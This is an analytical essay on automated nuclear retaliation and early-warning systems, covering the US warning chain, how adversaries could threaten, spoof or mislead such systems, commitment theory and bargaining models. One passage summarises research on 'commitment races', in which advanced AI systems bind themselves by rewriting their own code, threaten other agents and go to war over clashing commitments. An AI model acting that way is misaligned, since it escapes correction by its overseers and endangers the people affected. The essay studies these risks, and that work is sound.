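# Automated retaliation and early-warning systems: can they resist threats and misleading signals?

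## How automated warning and retaliation work, and how an adversary can act on them

An early-warning system is the sensors, computers and operators that detect a possible attack and report it to the people who decide how to respond. In automated retaliation, a machine starts the response to an attack under rules its owners set beforehand, with little or no human decision at the time. The United States, Russia and China all watch for nuclear missiles with satellites and radars, and computers already do much of this work. Automated retaliation is far rarer. The Soviet Union came closest with Perimeter, a partly automatic system for retaliating if a strike had killed its leaders.

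Automated warning and retaliation are both part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which covers the people, procedures and equipment through which a state orders, uses or withholds nuclear weapons. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe the "always/never" requirement on the American system. The weapons must always be available when the President orders their use, and they must never go off by accident or without that order. These demands conflict, because almost anything that makes a launch more certain also makes a mistaken launch easier. An adversary who understands this can interfere with the warning and the decision without attacking the weapons.

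### One warning, from sensor to launch

The American chain is unusually well documented, so it can serve as an example of the others. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, Blair (2019), a former launch officer for America's land-based Minuteman missiles, reconstructed minute by minute how the chain would respond to a Russian missile attack.

An infrared satellite detects the hot plume of a rising missile about a minute after launch and immediately sends its data to several command centres. The two most important here are NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that warns of air and missile attack on North America, and Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs US nuclear forces.

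Classification means distinguishing missiles from other sources of heat or motion, and then dangerous missiles from harmless ones. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 STRATCOM manual that Hayes obtained under freedom-of-information law. The manual lists aurora, solar glare and interference as background that can resemble a launch. STRATCOM can tune the system to report more or fewer doubtful events, but according to the manual, the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". Newer procedures may have replaced this manual, though it is hard to see how they could remove the trade-off between reporting too many doubtful events and too few.

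In Blair's timeline, the warning teams must report by the fourth minute whether they have no, medium or high confidence that North America faces a nuclear missile threat. This assessment step covers both what is happening and attribution, which means deciding who carried out an attack. A launch from a known missile field nearly settles who is responsible, but a launch from open ocean may not.

The main protection against error at this stage is a second kind of sensor. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* describes using two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. Specialists call this dual phenomenology. Suppose each sensor gave a false report in one watch out of a thousand. If their errors were independent, both would give a false report in the same watch only once in a million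 watches. That figure no longer holds if an opponent can deceive both sensors at once, because the errors are then linked.

It is not certain when the second source is required. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* that an American alert requires detection by at least two independent sensor systems. But in Blair's timeline, the President is notified between the fourth and ninth minutes, and ground radars confirm the attack only between the tenth and fifteenth. If Blair is right, satellite data alone can start the emergency conference, and the two-source check does more to prevent a mistaken final judgement than to prevent a false alarm from starting.

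At about the ninth minute, the STRATCOM commander briefs the President on the threat, the response options and their likely consequences, and recommends a response. Advisers may join the call, but the authority to order a launch lies with the President (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

The President authorises a launch by about the seventeenth minute, picking an option and proving his identity with a code. The Pentagon then sends out an order roughly half the length of a tweet. Missile crews check its codes and transmit the launch signals. The American land-based missiles leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27, after which nobody can recall them. The first Russian warheads land between minutes 27 and 30.

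### Where a machine can replace a person

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a design standard from the US aviation regulator, defines automation as a device doing independently what a person used to do. That definition applies to each function separately. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed four classes of function that designers can automate to different extents: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Asking whether a nuclear system "is automated" is therefore too coarse. The table lists the six steps of the warning chain and the machine's part in each; the middle column draws on Saltini and colleagues and the Department of Defense.

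| Step | What machines do in the US system | What full replacement of the person would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Sensors scan and transmit continuously | Little is left to replace |
| Classification | Software raises an alert when heat or trajectory data pass preset thresholds | The machine passes on or drops alerts with no operator's check |
| Assessment | Algorithms merge sensor data and predict impact points and times | The machine declares that an attack is under way, and by whom |
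| Recommendation | Software displays options and their consequences | The machine picks the option that leaders see |
| Authorisation | None: the President decides | The machine issues the order when its conditions hold |
| Launch | Software composes the coded order once a person has decided | Weapons fire without crews |

The first three rows cover automated warning, the fourth covers automated advice, and the last two cover automated launch. Most governments that discuss the subject draw the line at automated launch. That is the right place for it, but it still permits a good deal of automation in warning and advice. Agahi (2026) points out in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that software may detect launches well but lack the political and military context to judge whether a launch is a threat. People have supplied that context before, as a Soviet duty officer did in 1983 when he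 judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false.

A person with formal authority to decide may in practice only approve a machine's recommendation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US lieutenant general, warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, which time pressure and stress make worse. He adds that leaders may not know that software has shaped the information they see.

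*Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) describes a related problem in China, where military researchers want to merge data from many sensors into a single automated assessment. Merging the data reduces the effect of noise from any one sensor and keeps the system working if one fails. But an operator who sees only the merged assessment may be unable to tell whether two physically different sensors agreed. The check that dual phenomenology provides could then be lost even if no one has automated the launch. Richter and Tom think it unlikely that China maintains automated retaliation, but they acknowledge that its rules for confirming an attack are hard to assess from outside.

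### Why short flight times create pressure to automate

A state that detects incoming missiles can respond in two ways. Launch on warning means launching nuclear weapons after sensors report the missiles but before they land. Retaliation after impact means waiting for the explosions and then launching whatever weapons are left. Waiting is a real option only for a state with a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. Submarines at sea are the usual example. Missiles in fixed silos are less likely to survive because the attacker knows where they are.

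Launch on warning became possible as sensors improved. According to the declassified record assembled by the National Security Archive, the first American missile-warning radars gave about fifteen minutes' notice, and satellites made the option more workable in the early 1970s. Insiders disagreed about it from the start. A later National Security Archive collection on the strategy's critics (2019) records that the science adviser Richard Garwin saw it as a way to strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later a Reagan administration official, attacked it in the *Washington Post*. Supporters such as Garwin argue that an attacker has less reason to fire if he expects the silos to be empty when his warheads arrive. The objection is that the response then depends on a sensor report that may be wrong.

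In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis calculates that a missile flight of about thirty minutes leaves the President at best two or three minutes to weigh the options. Blair allows seven minutes for deliberation, but the radars are still confirming the attack for most of that time. If confirmation takes until the fifteenth minute, two minutes are left, which agrees with Lewis's estimate.

Missiles with shorter flights leave even less time. Hayes reports that US commanders facing regional missiles have adopted what they call "assured" warning, which puts speed first and accepts more false reports. Operators in that regional system must normally take two separate actions to release a warning message, but in a crisis the site commander may cut this to one. The arrangement makes sense for getting troops under cover, but it can remove a check against error just when an adversary is making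 threats.

This supports separate arguments for automated warning and automated launch. There is a reasonable case for automated warning because faster detection and assessment give the President a few more minutes to decide. The argument for automated launch applies when there is no time left to decide. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a US defence research centre, considers an attack aimed at national leadership the most worrying threat to decision time. If such an attack could kill the people who can authorise retaliation before they give the order, a state can give others authority in advance or leave the order to a machine.

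Short missile flight times pressure a state to decide within half an hour only if it doubts that enough of its weapons and commanders would survive an attack. Shanahan gives the example of AI that reliably finds submarines and mobile launchers, which could create that doubt. A state that feared such tracking would have a new reason to launch early, or to let a machine do so.

### Three routes to leverage

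In this section, a signal is anything observable that bears on whether an attack is coming, such as a rocket plume, a radar track, a troop movement or a speech, whether or not anyone meant to send it. A threat is a declared intention to do harm unless the other side complies. A commitment is a step a party takes to remove or penalise its own later choices, so that others expect it to do what it promised. Leverage is a concession or freedom of action that an adversary gains by a threat or signal and would not have had without it. For example, an adversary gains no leverage if it threatens a state and the state withdraws ships it was going to withdraw anyway.

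An adversary who provokes or deceives an automated retaliation system seldom wants it to fire at him. He may want its owner to be afraid of it, or he may want the system to be slow, mistrusted or aimed at someone else. Suppose a state called Arden owns such a system, and its rival Brack wants control of a strait between them.

**Threatening the owner.** Brack threatens to sink Arden's patrol ships unless they leave the strait, and adds that any fighting might set off Arden's machine and ruin both countries. Arden's leaders cannot rule this out, so they withdraw the ships.

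In this case the machine puts Arden, its owner, at a disadvantage. Its builders hoped it would deter Brack, because Arden could no longer back down. The outcome depends on who can still step away from the danger, and on whether each side knows who can.

An adversary can send ambiguous or false signals. Suppose Brack fires unannounced test rockets on paths that look like an attack, month after month, until Arden raises the amount of evidence its machine requires before retaliating. The machine is then more likely to treat a small real strike as another test.

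Besides launching test rockets, Brack could spoof a sensor by feeding it false data, so that it registers something that is not there. It could also stage a false-flag attack, making a third state appear responsible. False information can also enter through sources other than satellites. Shanahan expects adversaries to use faked recordings of leaders and tailored disinformation to manipulate the indicators that warning staff watch.

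An adversary can exploit doubt about what triggers automated retaliation. Suppose Arden declares that its machine will answer any "major attack" but never defines the phrase, so Brack seizes one small island and waits. When the machine does not retaliate, Brack's planners conclude that the threshold is higher and prepare to seize another island.

States sometimes create such doubt on purpose. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication (AFDP) 3-72* calls American policy on a nuclear response to battlefield use of weapons of mass destruction "purposely vague". The stated reason is that an adversary then can neither predict the response nor assume that none will come. That reasoning suits a President, who can decide at the time, but it less clearly suits a machine, because its rule is already set and an opponent may be able to discover it by trial.

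Closing one of these routes tends to open another. If Arden publishes its exact rule, Brack no longer has to guess what will trigger retaliation, but it also learns how far it can go without triggering it and which signals to fake. Requiring more evidence before the machine fires makes it harder to trigger with false signals, but also makes it more likely to miss a real attack. If Arden removes its leaders' power to switch the machine off, Brack can't gain anything by threatening them into doing so, but every false alarm becomes more dangerous because they can't stop the machine from responding.

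### What "robust" means

An automated system is robust, in the sense used from here on, if an adversary does no better by threatening or misleading it than by refraining, and if the system does not buy this with an unacceptable risk of mistaken retaliation. Let R be the result that the adversary can expect if he refrains, and V(a) the result he can expect from an act a, where a is any threat or misleading signal within his means. The system must satisfy two conditions:

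- V(a) ≤ R for every such act a;
- q ≤ q\*, where q is the probability of mistaken retaliation over a stated period and q\* is the highest probability that the owner is prepared to accept.

Mistaken retaliation includes responding to an attack that never happened and responding against the wrong state. Discouraging threats and avoiding mistaken retaliation are both necessary. A machine that never fires has a q of zero but doesn't discourage threats. A machine that fires at every alarm might deter threats against its owner, but it would also fire when a bad sensor reading caused a false alarm.

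There is no agreed figure for q\*, and small annual risks add up. A one-in-a-thousand chance of mistaken retaliation each year comes to about 5 per cent over fifty years, and a one-in-a-hundred chance to about 40 per cent. Those sums assume that the risk stays constant, which is optimistic because an adversary can choose when to act. Engineers can measure how often aurora or solar glare produces a false report, but that rate is little guide to how the sensor performs against someone who has studied it and picks the input most likely to fool it. Whether a system meets the first condition also depends on the adversary's means. An unchanged system that meets it today can fail it next year because a rival has learned to deceive the radars as well as the satellites.

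## Commitment theory: when a machine that cannot back down defeats a threat

An adversary gains nothing from a threat that cannot change what the other side does. The main theoretical argument for automated retaliation starts from this point. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling argued that a bargainer can become stronger by giving up a choice, provided the opponent knows this. Much later work on nuclear threats uses his ideas, including work by people who think he was wrong about how states behave.

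### How giving up a choice can help

One of Schelling's examples is a house sale. A buyer values a house at $20,000, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000, forfeiting $5,000 if he pays more. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 altogether, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he is not bluffing when he refuses to go above $16,000. The seller can accept that price or lose the sale.

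But the seller can offer the third person a small sum to cancel the bet, and threaten to accept $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third person with nothing. If someone can cancel a commitment, the bargaining moves to that person, who in the case of automated retaliation is whoever can switch the machine off.

A state that would certainly fight back when attacked needs no commitment to make its threat believable; it only has to say so. Commitment matters when the state would rather not carry out the threat when the time comes, which may be true of nuclear retaliation. Once the missiles have landed, firing back saves nobody and may bring another strike on whatever is left, so an attacker might expect the surviving leaders to hold back. If a machine launches without them, that expectation is wrong. The attacker then has what lawyers call the "last clear chance" to prevent an accident,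 and Schelling describes commitment as a way of leaving that chance with the opponent.

### Chicken in numbers

The game of Chicken shows both the advantage and the danger. Two drivers head straight at each other, and whoever swerves loses face. Take the dispute between Arden and Brack over the strait as a game of this kind, with Arden's result first in each cell:

| | Brack yields | Brack stands firm |
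|---|---|---|
| Arden yields | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| Arden stands firm | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Let p be the probability that Brack stands firm. If Arden stands firm, its expected result is (1 − p) − 10p, or 1 − 11p. If Arden yields, its expected result is −p. Standing firm is better only when 1 − 11p is greater than −p, which means p must be below 10 per cent. If the result of a collision were −1,000 instead of −10, p would have to be below one in a thousand.

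If Arden commits itself to standing firm and Brack learns of this before choosing, Brack yields, because yielding loses it 1 and standing firm loses it 10. Arden then gains 1. Brack could have done the same to Arden. If each side independently commits with probability one half, without knowing whether the other has committed, both stand firm a quarter of the time. If an uncommitted side always yields, each side loses 2.5 on average, whereas both would get 0 if neither committed.

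### Tying hands and sinking costs

A state can make a threat believable without handing the decision to a machine. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two methods. Leaders tie their hands when they ensure they will suffer later for not carrying out the threat, for example by making a public promise that voters would punish them for breaking. They sink costs when they spend money at the outset, for example by mobilising troops. A sunk cost does not affect the later choice between fighting and backing down, because the money is gone either way. It can still make the threat more believable, because an opponent may reason that a state that cared less would not have spent the money.

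The owner of an automated retaliation system sinks costs by building the sensors and bunkers, and ties its own hands by switching the machine on. Ordinary hand-tying still lets the owner back down at a penalty, but a machine without an off switch removes that option.

Many military preparations both sink costs and tie hands. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) points out that mobilisation costs money whatever happens and also improves the chance of winning a war. In its model a state can sometimes bluff successfully, which it cannot do in models where a signal only sinks costs or only ties hands. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment in which both kinds of signal affected how members of Israel's parliament assessed resolve. Other researchers have tested automated threats.

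Fearon concluded that leaders should generally prefer tying their hands where they can, even though it locks them in and raises the risk of war. Reiter (2025), in the *Introduction* to his book *Untied Hands*, replies that leaders mostly sink costs instead and keep their freedom to stay out of what he calls "the wrong war". According to Reiter, no state since 1945, including the Soviet Union with its Perimeter system, has tried to make its threats more believable by letting a computer start a war.

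Reiter thinks leaders avoid commitments partly because some would work, and would drag a country into a war it did not want. His evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt that many states will build a machine that cannot back down, but it is a weaker guide to how such a machine would affect an adversary.

### Kahn's doomsday machine

Kahn (2014), in *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*, describes a complete commitment. The text is an excerpt from *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), which Kahn wrote as a nuclear strategist at RAND, an American research organisation. He supposed that the United States could, for about $10 billion, bury a device able to kill everyone on Earth and connect it to a computer and hundreds of sensors across the country. If five nuclear bombs exploded over American territory, the computer would set the device off. Coding errors aside, this looks like an ideal deterrent to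 a direct attack, because a Soviet leader who ordered one would also be killing his own population.

Kahn meant the machine as a caricature of the strategic thinking of his time, and he rejected it. His main objection was that the machine makes deterrence as reliable as possible but leaves nobody able to intervene if it fails, and one failure kills everyone. An owner would have to set q\*, the highest acceptable probability of mistaken retaliation, extremely close to zero, and coding errors alone might push the actual probability above that limit.

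Returning control to people did not satisfy him either. He doubted that any government would spend billions to give a few individuals that power over the whole world. He added that many people would see building the machine as the most provocative act short of an attack, and some would consider it worse than an attack. He thought most decision-makers would rather accommodate the enemy to the point of surrender, or accept a large risk of surprise attack, than buy the machine.

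Kahn also described a less extreme arrangement, the Homicide Pact Machine, in which each side automatically destroys the other if deterrence fails. He considered the idea dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre.

### Threats that leave something to chance

Kahn's machine threatens certain destruction, which is often more than its owner needs. Schelling worked out when a smaller, uncertain threat works better, and his calculation applies directly to how a retaliation machine is set.

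Suppose Brack is considering seizing an island. If it seizes the island and no war follows, Brack gets 1 and Arden gets 0. If it leaves the island alone, Arden gets 1 and Brack gets 0. If there is a war, each gets −10. Arden sets its machine to start a war with probability π if Brack seizes the island. Brack's expected payoff from seizing it is then (1 − π) − 10π, which is negative when π is greater than 1/11, or about 9 per cent. A 10 per cent chance of war is therefore enough to deter Brack, provided it understands the threat.

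Now suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the threat fails for a reason unrelated to its size, perhaps because the message never arrives or Brack cannot control its own commanders. Arden's expected result is then 0.8 − 0.2 × 10π. Under these assumptions, a machine that always retaliates (π = 1) gives Arden −1.2, which is worse than the 0 it would get with no machine and no threat. A machine that retaliates one time in ten (π = 0.1) gives Arden 0.6.

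Accidents have a similar effect. Leaving aside the 20 per cent failure, if the chance that the machine fires on Brack after it has complied is a tenth of π, certain retaliation (π = 1) gives Arden 0.9 − 0.1 × 10, or −0.1. Setting π to 0.1 gives it 0.89.

Schelling acknowledged that treating the chance of failure as independent of the size of the threat was a rather special assumption. If opponents differ in how much risk they will tolerate, a higher π deters more of them, and the best setting may be well above the minimum.

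A threat of this kind needs a source of chance outside the threatener's control. If Arden's leaders say they may or may not retaliate but keep the choice for themselves, Brack can guess that they will choose not to. Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" avoids this problem because even the leaders cannot be sure whether war will follow. When forces go on alert in a crisis, a false alarm, a misread order or a panicking officer could start a war that no government chose. Brinkmanship means deliberately raising that shared risk. Schelling compared the brink to a slope that gets steeper further down, where a person may slip despite trying not to.

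Reiter doubts that brinkmanship has worked. He reviewed two data sets of attempts at coercion involving nuclear-armed states and found no success that came from fear of accidental escalation, with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 as a partial exception. He also calls the danger of accidental war in a crisis trivial, but the lack of accidental wars is weak evidence for this. If each of fifty crises carried a 1 per cent risk of accidental war, there would still be about a 60 per cent chance that none occurred.

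### Punishing an attack and refusing to concede

A commitment to punish an attack is different from a commitment to refuse concessions under threat, and automated retaliation provides only the first. Arden's machine would have punished an attack by Brack in the strait, but Arden's leaders still withdrew the ships under threat, which the machine did nothing to prevent.

Suppose the strait is worth 1 to Brack, and Brack has bound itself to attack if Arden refuses to leave. If Brack would lose k by attacking, it gains on average from the threat when the probability that Arden concedes is above k/(1 + k). Without retaliation, k might be 1, and Brack needs that probability to be above one half. If retaliation raises k to 10, the probability must be above about 91 per cent. Retaliation therefore makes threats less attractive, but Brack will still make one if it is confident enough that Arden's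 leaders will concede. If Brack is only bluffing, it loses nothing when Arden refuses, so any chance of a concession makes the threat worthwhile. If Arden's policy is always to refuse, that chance is zero, and Brack gains nothing from either a bluff or a real threat.

Schelling collected everyday examples of this policy. Some trucks carry signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm and lock. Banks put time locks on their vaults, and police forces issue numbered traffic tickets that an officer cannot erase after writing in the licence number. These devices deter robbers and angry motorists without hurting them, because the person being threatened cannot give them what they want.

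How much either commitment achieves depends on who is making the threat:

| Who makes the threat | Commitment to punish an attack | Commitment to refuse concessions |
|---|---|---|
| A rational threatener who can still back down | Makes an attack more costly, but he may still threaten if he expects a concession | Removes the gain, so he has no reason to threaten |
| An irrational threatener who ignores costs | Does not stop him, and both sides suffer | Does not stop him, and the owner loses any chance of buying him off |
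| A threatener already committed to attack unless he gets his way | Comes too late and makes the disaster mutual | Comes too late and brings on an attack that a concession would have prevented |

Refusal is therefore a bet that enough threateners are of the first kind. If Arden loses 1 with each concession and 10 with each attack, refusal is the better policy when a habit of conceding would invite more than ten demands for every attack that refusing provokes. If it loses 1,000 with each attack, the habit would have to invite more than a thousand. The policy is therefore difficult to apply to nuclear threats, where the benefit of never giving in has to outweigh the enormous harm of being wrong about one opponent.

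It is also unclear how a state would automate a refusal. Most of Schelling's political examples involve limits on somebody's authority. A negotiator may have no instructions to discuss a subject, or a legislature may fix a country's position by law and then not meet again in time to change it. Taking away the leaders' off switch also limits their power to give in, but only to demands that concern the machine itself, so they could still withdraw Arden's ships from the strait.

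### What a commitment needs in order to work

A commitment influences only an opponent who learns of it before acting. In the earlier game of Chicken, if Brack will stand firm unless it learns that Arden has committed, and the probability that it learns in time is s, Arden's expected result from committing is s − 10(1 − s). This is better than the loss of 1 from yielding only when s is above 9/11, or about 82 per cent. Schelling noted that poor communication can even help the side that cannot be reached. An opponent who knows that his messages will not get through cannot deter that side by announcing his own commitment, so he has to restrain himself.

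The opponent also has to believe that the commitment will hold after it has failed to deter. Both sides would then like to cancel it, since carrying it out hurts them both, and a clever opponent will plan for the owner to back down. The threat is weaker if the owner keeps any discretion or if the opponent suspects a hidden off switch. Proving that no such switch exists is a separate problem of secrecy and verification.

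Timing also matters because Arden's commitment cannot change what Brack does if Brack has already bound itself to act. For this reason, Schelling advises a state that expects a threat to act or commit itself before the other side makes the threat.

The trigger must match the act the owner wants to prevent. Kahn's computer reacts to five nuclear explosions, so it does not respond to four, or to the seizure of a strait. Schelling recommended tying threats to visible deeds rather than intentions, even if the line is arbitrary. His example was penalising people for carrying weapons instead of for using them. This suits a machine, because a sensor can register an explosion or a missile track but not a motive. Relying on visible deeds also creates errors, because the deed is only a stand-in for the harm, as with Brack's test rockets.

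Schelling also suggested dividing a large threat into smaller ones, so that an opponent who ignores the first learns from a modest punishment that the rest are real. A machine whose only response is all-out war cannot divide its threat this way.

### The race to commit first

If the side that commits first wins, each side has a reason to hurry. Kahn described such a race with another imaginary device, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine. Its computer would monitor world affairs and blow up the world if the Soviet Union broke any rule in a criminal code written by the United States. He expected the Soviets to rush to build their own machine and publish their own code first. The two codes would almost certainly conflict, since the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side from having a doomsday machine.

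Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, extended the worry to advanced AI systems. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will itself give in to credible threats unless it cares enough about its reputation. The agent that commits first can therefore control the others. Which agent counts as first depends on what each learns about the others before choosing, which may not match the order in time.

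The race leads agents to commit before they have thought enough, and they may make incompatible commitments. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullying severely, but they use different formulas for a fair bargain. A demand that one considers reasonable counts as bullying to the other, and when they meet they go to war. The same can happen when two sides divide a territory. If one will fight rather than accept less than 55 per cent and the other will fight rather than accept less than half, no peaceful split is possible, although each may think its own rule is defensive.

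One objection is that capable agents would foresee this problem and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early is strongest when an agent knows least. Another objection is that costly fights and submission to threats are fairly rare among people today. He answers that people find it hard to bind themselves, while an AI system might do so by changing its own code, and that reputation may restrain an AI less. He presents the problem as serious and possible, but not certain.

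*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) was at first more optimistic about artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people. It argued that an agent can resist pressure by making its own commitment before simulating its rival. Its author later reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument and claimed only that the method could stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster. Even if this is right, the method only limits the damage after the sides have raced to commit.

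For states, Reiter's history is a better reply than any of these. Governments have had the means to race to commit first since the 1950s, but have mostly chosen not to because they wanted to keep a way out of war. Leaders who expect to die in a first strike, or who believe that a rival is about to commit, might not show the same restraint. A waiting period might help in that case. Each side would announce its commitment before it became binding, leaving time for either to withdraw if the two commitments clashed. Both would have to accept the rule, and they might then race to announce first.

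### The same device in an aggressor's hands

Schelling imagined an automated machine for coercion, a small black box containing a roulette wheel and a device that would certainly start a total war if triggered. The wheel spins once a day, with a known chance of triggering the device. The owner demonstrates to the Russians that the box will keep running until they meet his demands and that he cannot stop it before then, so he never has to claim that he would choose war.

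Deterrence is easier than this kind of coercion because a machine built to deter can sit idle until the opponent acts. A machine built to compel must immediately endanger both its owner and the target, so the daily chance of disaster has to be small. At 1 per cent a week, Schelling's illustrative figure, the total risk reaches about 10 per cent after ten weeks and 41 per cent after a year. Schelling added that a more automatic machine may be less risky for its owner, because the target has less reason to hold out in the hope that the owner will back down.

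An aggressor can also avoid that ongoing risk by acting first and automating afterwards. Suppose Brack seizes the strait while Arden is unprepared, then announces that a machine will retaliate against any attempt to retake it. The machine now has all the advantages of a deterrent, even though it protects something Brack took by force. Arden is left with the last clear chance to avoid a war. Schelling describes the general tactic as moving into a position from which only an open act by the other side can dislodge you.

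Kahn expected neither superpower to build a doomsday machine, chiefly because both were broadly satisfied with the existing order. That reason does not apply to a state that wants to overturn the order. Arden's best protection is a settled policy of refusing such demands, but Brack has to know about the policy before the box starts running. Once the box is running and Brack truly cannot stop it, refusing only prolongs the risk for both sides.

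## Bargaining theory: designs meant to make threats unprofitable or less destructive

Even with Brack's black box running, both countries would be better off with some settlement than with a war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fail to reach one. War takes lives and money, so both sides would have gained by agreeing beforehand to the terms on which it ends. The same reasoning shows how automated retaliation can help or spoil a negotiation.

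### The bargaining range

Fearon imagines two players who must divide $100. They can agree on a split or fight at a cost of $20 each, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20), so any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both than a fight.

The dispute over the strait works the same way if the two countries can share its traffic. Let x be Arden's share, from 0 to 1, and p the probability that Arden wins a war and takes all the traffic. In a war, Arden loses cA and Brack loses cB, both measured as shares of the traffic. Arden prefers peace when x is above p − cA, and Brack prefers it when x is below p + cB. The shares between these two limits are the bargaining range. If p is 0.60, cA is 0.10 and cB is 0.15, both sides prefer peace whenever Arden gets between 50 and 75 per cent.

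This result assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling and that they can divide the issue. Fearon thought few issues are truly indivisible, since states can add payments to a deal, trade one issue against another or draw lots. Powell (2006) went further and argued that a bargaining range exists even when an issue is indivisible.

Automated retaliation can change the costs of war or the advantage of striking first. The table uses invented numbers to show both effects.

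| Arrangement | What changes | Arden's share under settlements that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|
| No automated retaliation | Nothing | 50–75% |
| A machine that hurts Brack | Brack's cost rises to 0.35 | 50–95% |
| A machine whose use brings a counterstrike | Arden's cost rises to 0.40 and Brack's to 0.35 | 20–95% |
| Launch computers that a first strike can disable | Arden wins with probability 0.70 if it strikes first and 0.50 if Brack does | 60–65% |
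| The same weakness, but worse | These probabilities become 0.80 and 0.40 | None |

A wider range makes peace easier to reach, but the terms may be worse for the machine's owner. In Fearon's model, a state that can seize territory as a fait accompli takes as much as it can without provoking a war. If Brack moves first and knows Arden's costs of war, Arden keeps 50 per cent without a machine but only 20 per cent with one that makes war ruinous for both, unless the seizure itself sets the machine off.

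The last two rows show the danger of a system that works well only for whoever fires first. Each side must now get enough from the settlement to give up the advantage of a surprise attack. When the gain in Arden's chance of winning from striking first rather than second exceeds cA + cB, no share satisfies both. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but neither can trust the other not to shoot him in the back. A machine that reliably retaliates after a first strike reduces this danger by taking away much of what the attacker hoped to gain.

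Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out peace altogether. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the value of attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that July. He thinks it more likely that these advantages narrow the bargaining range, which makes other causes of war harder to overcome.

### Why states miss a settlement

States have private knowledge of their strength and resolve, and reason to hide or exaggerate both. Suppose Brack is about to seize part of the strait and does not know whether a war would cost Arden 0.10 or 0.40. Arden will fight if it would keep less than 50 per cent and its costs are low, but it will accept 20 per cent if they are high. Brack can take half without provoking a war. If it takes 80 per cent, it gets 0.80 if Arden's costs are high and a war worth 0.25 if they are low. Taking 80 per cent is therefore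 the better bet if Brack thinks the chance that Arden's costs are high is above 45 per cent. If automated retaliation raises Brack's cost of war to 0.35, war is worth only 0.05 to Brack, and the chance must be above 60 per cent for taking 80 per cent to be the better bet.

Arden could announce that its costs are low, but it would want to say so even if they were high, so Brack learns nothing. Fearon gives the example of July 1914, when Germany's foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" and German leaders paid little attention to the Russian warnings that followed. Giving proof can also put a state at a disadvantage. Before its war with Russia in 1904, Japan knew that its army was stronger than the Russians believed, but explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. The owner of a retaliation machine has the same problem if evidence that the machine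 works would also help a rival defeat it.

Even when both sides know everything, they may not be able to trust each other to keep an agreement. Suppose Arden has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war this year and a 60 per cent chance from next year, when a new automated system enters service. A year's full use of the strait is worth 1, each side values next year's benefits at 90 per cent of this year's, and the winner of a war keeps the strait for good. War would do Brack damage equal to 2 on the same scale.

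From next year, Arden can demand 80 per cent, because Brack would rather accept that than fight. Even if Arden gives up the whole strait this year, peace is worth only 2.8 to Brack (1 now and 0.2 a year afterwards), while fighting now is worth 4. Arden would promise to demand less later, but nothing holds it to that promise, so Brack attacks. On Fearon's account, a declining state in this position fears the peace terms it will have to accept, not an invasion. He adds that the rising state may gain by limiting its own new strength. An owner might therefore be safer if it delayed or weakened a system that its rival expected to shift the balance of power sharply.

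Several researchers have proposed designs that would let software agents make enforceable promises, reveal secrets safely or limit the damage when they fail to agree. The designs are for artificial agents in general, not for missile warning or nuclear forces, and the military examples in this literature are thought experiments.

### Programs that read each other's code

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from the fact that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read. Tennenholtz had internet agents in mind, such as those that bid in online auctions.

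Suppose Arden and Brack must each decide whether to keep their launch systems on high alert. Each gets 3 if both stand down and 2 if both stay on alert. If only one stays on alert, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each side does better by staying on alert whatever the other does, so both stay on alert and each gets 2.

Now suppose each country hands the decision to a program that can read the other's code. Arden submits a program that stands down if Brack's program is identical to its own, and otherwise stays on alert. If Brack submits the same program, both countries stand down. If Brack submits anything else, Arden stays on alert and Brack gets at most 2 instead of 3. Neither country can gain by changing only its own program, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

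Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can support a wide range of bargains in any game, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if all the others did their worst to it. That condition is easy to meet when the worst is nuclear war. Two programs could lock in a fair division of the strait, or one that leaves Arden barely better off than a ruined country. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group concerned with reducing suffering, acknowledges in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that transparent code can make aggressive commitments, as well as cooperative ones, more credible.

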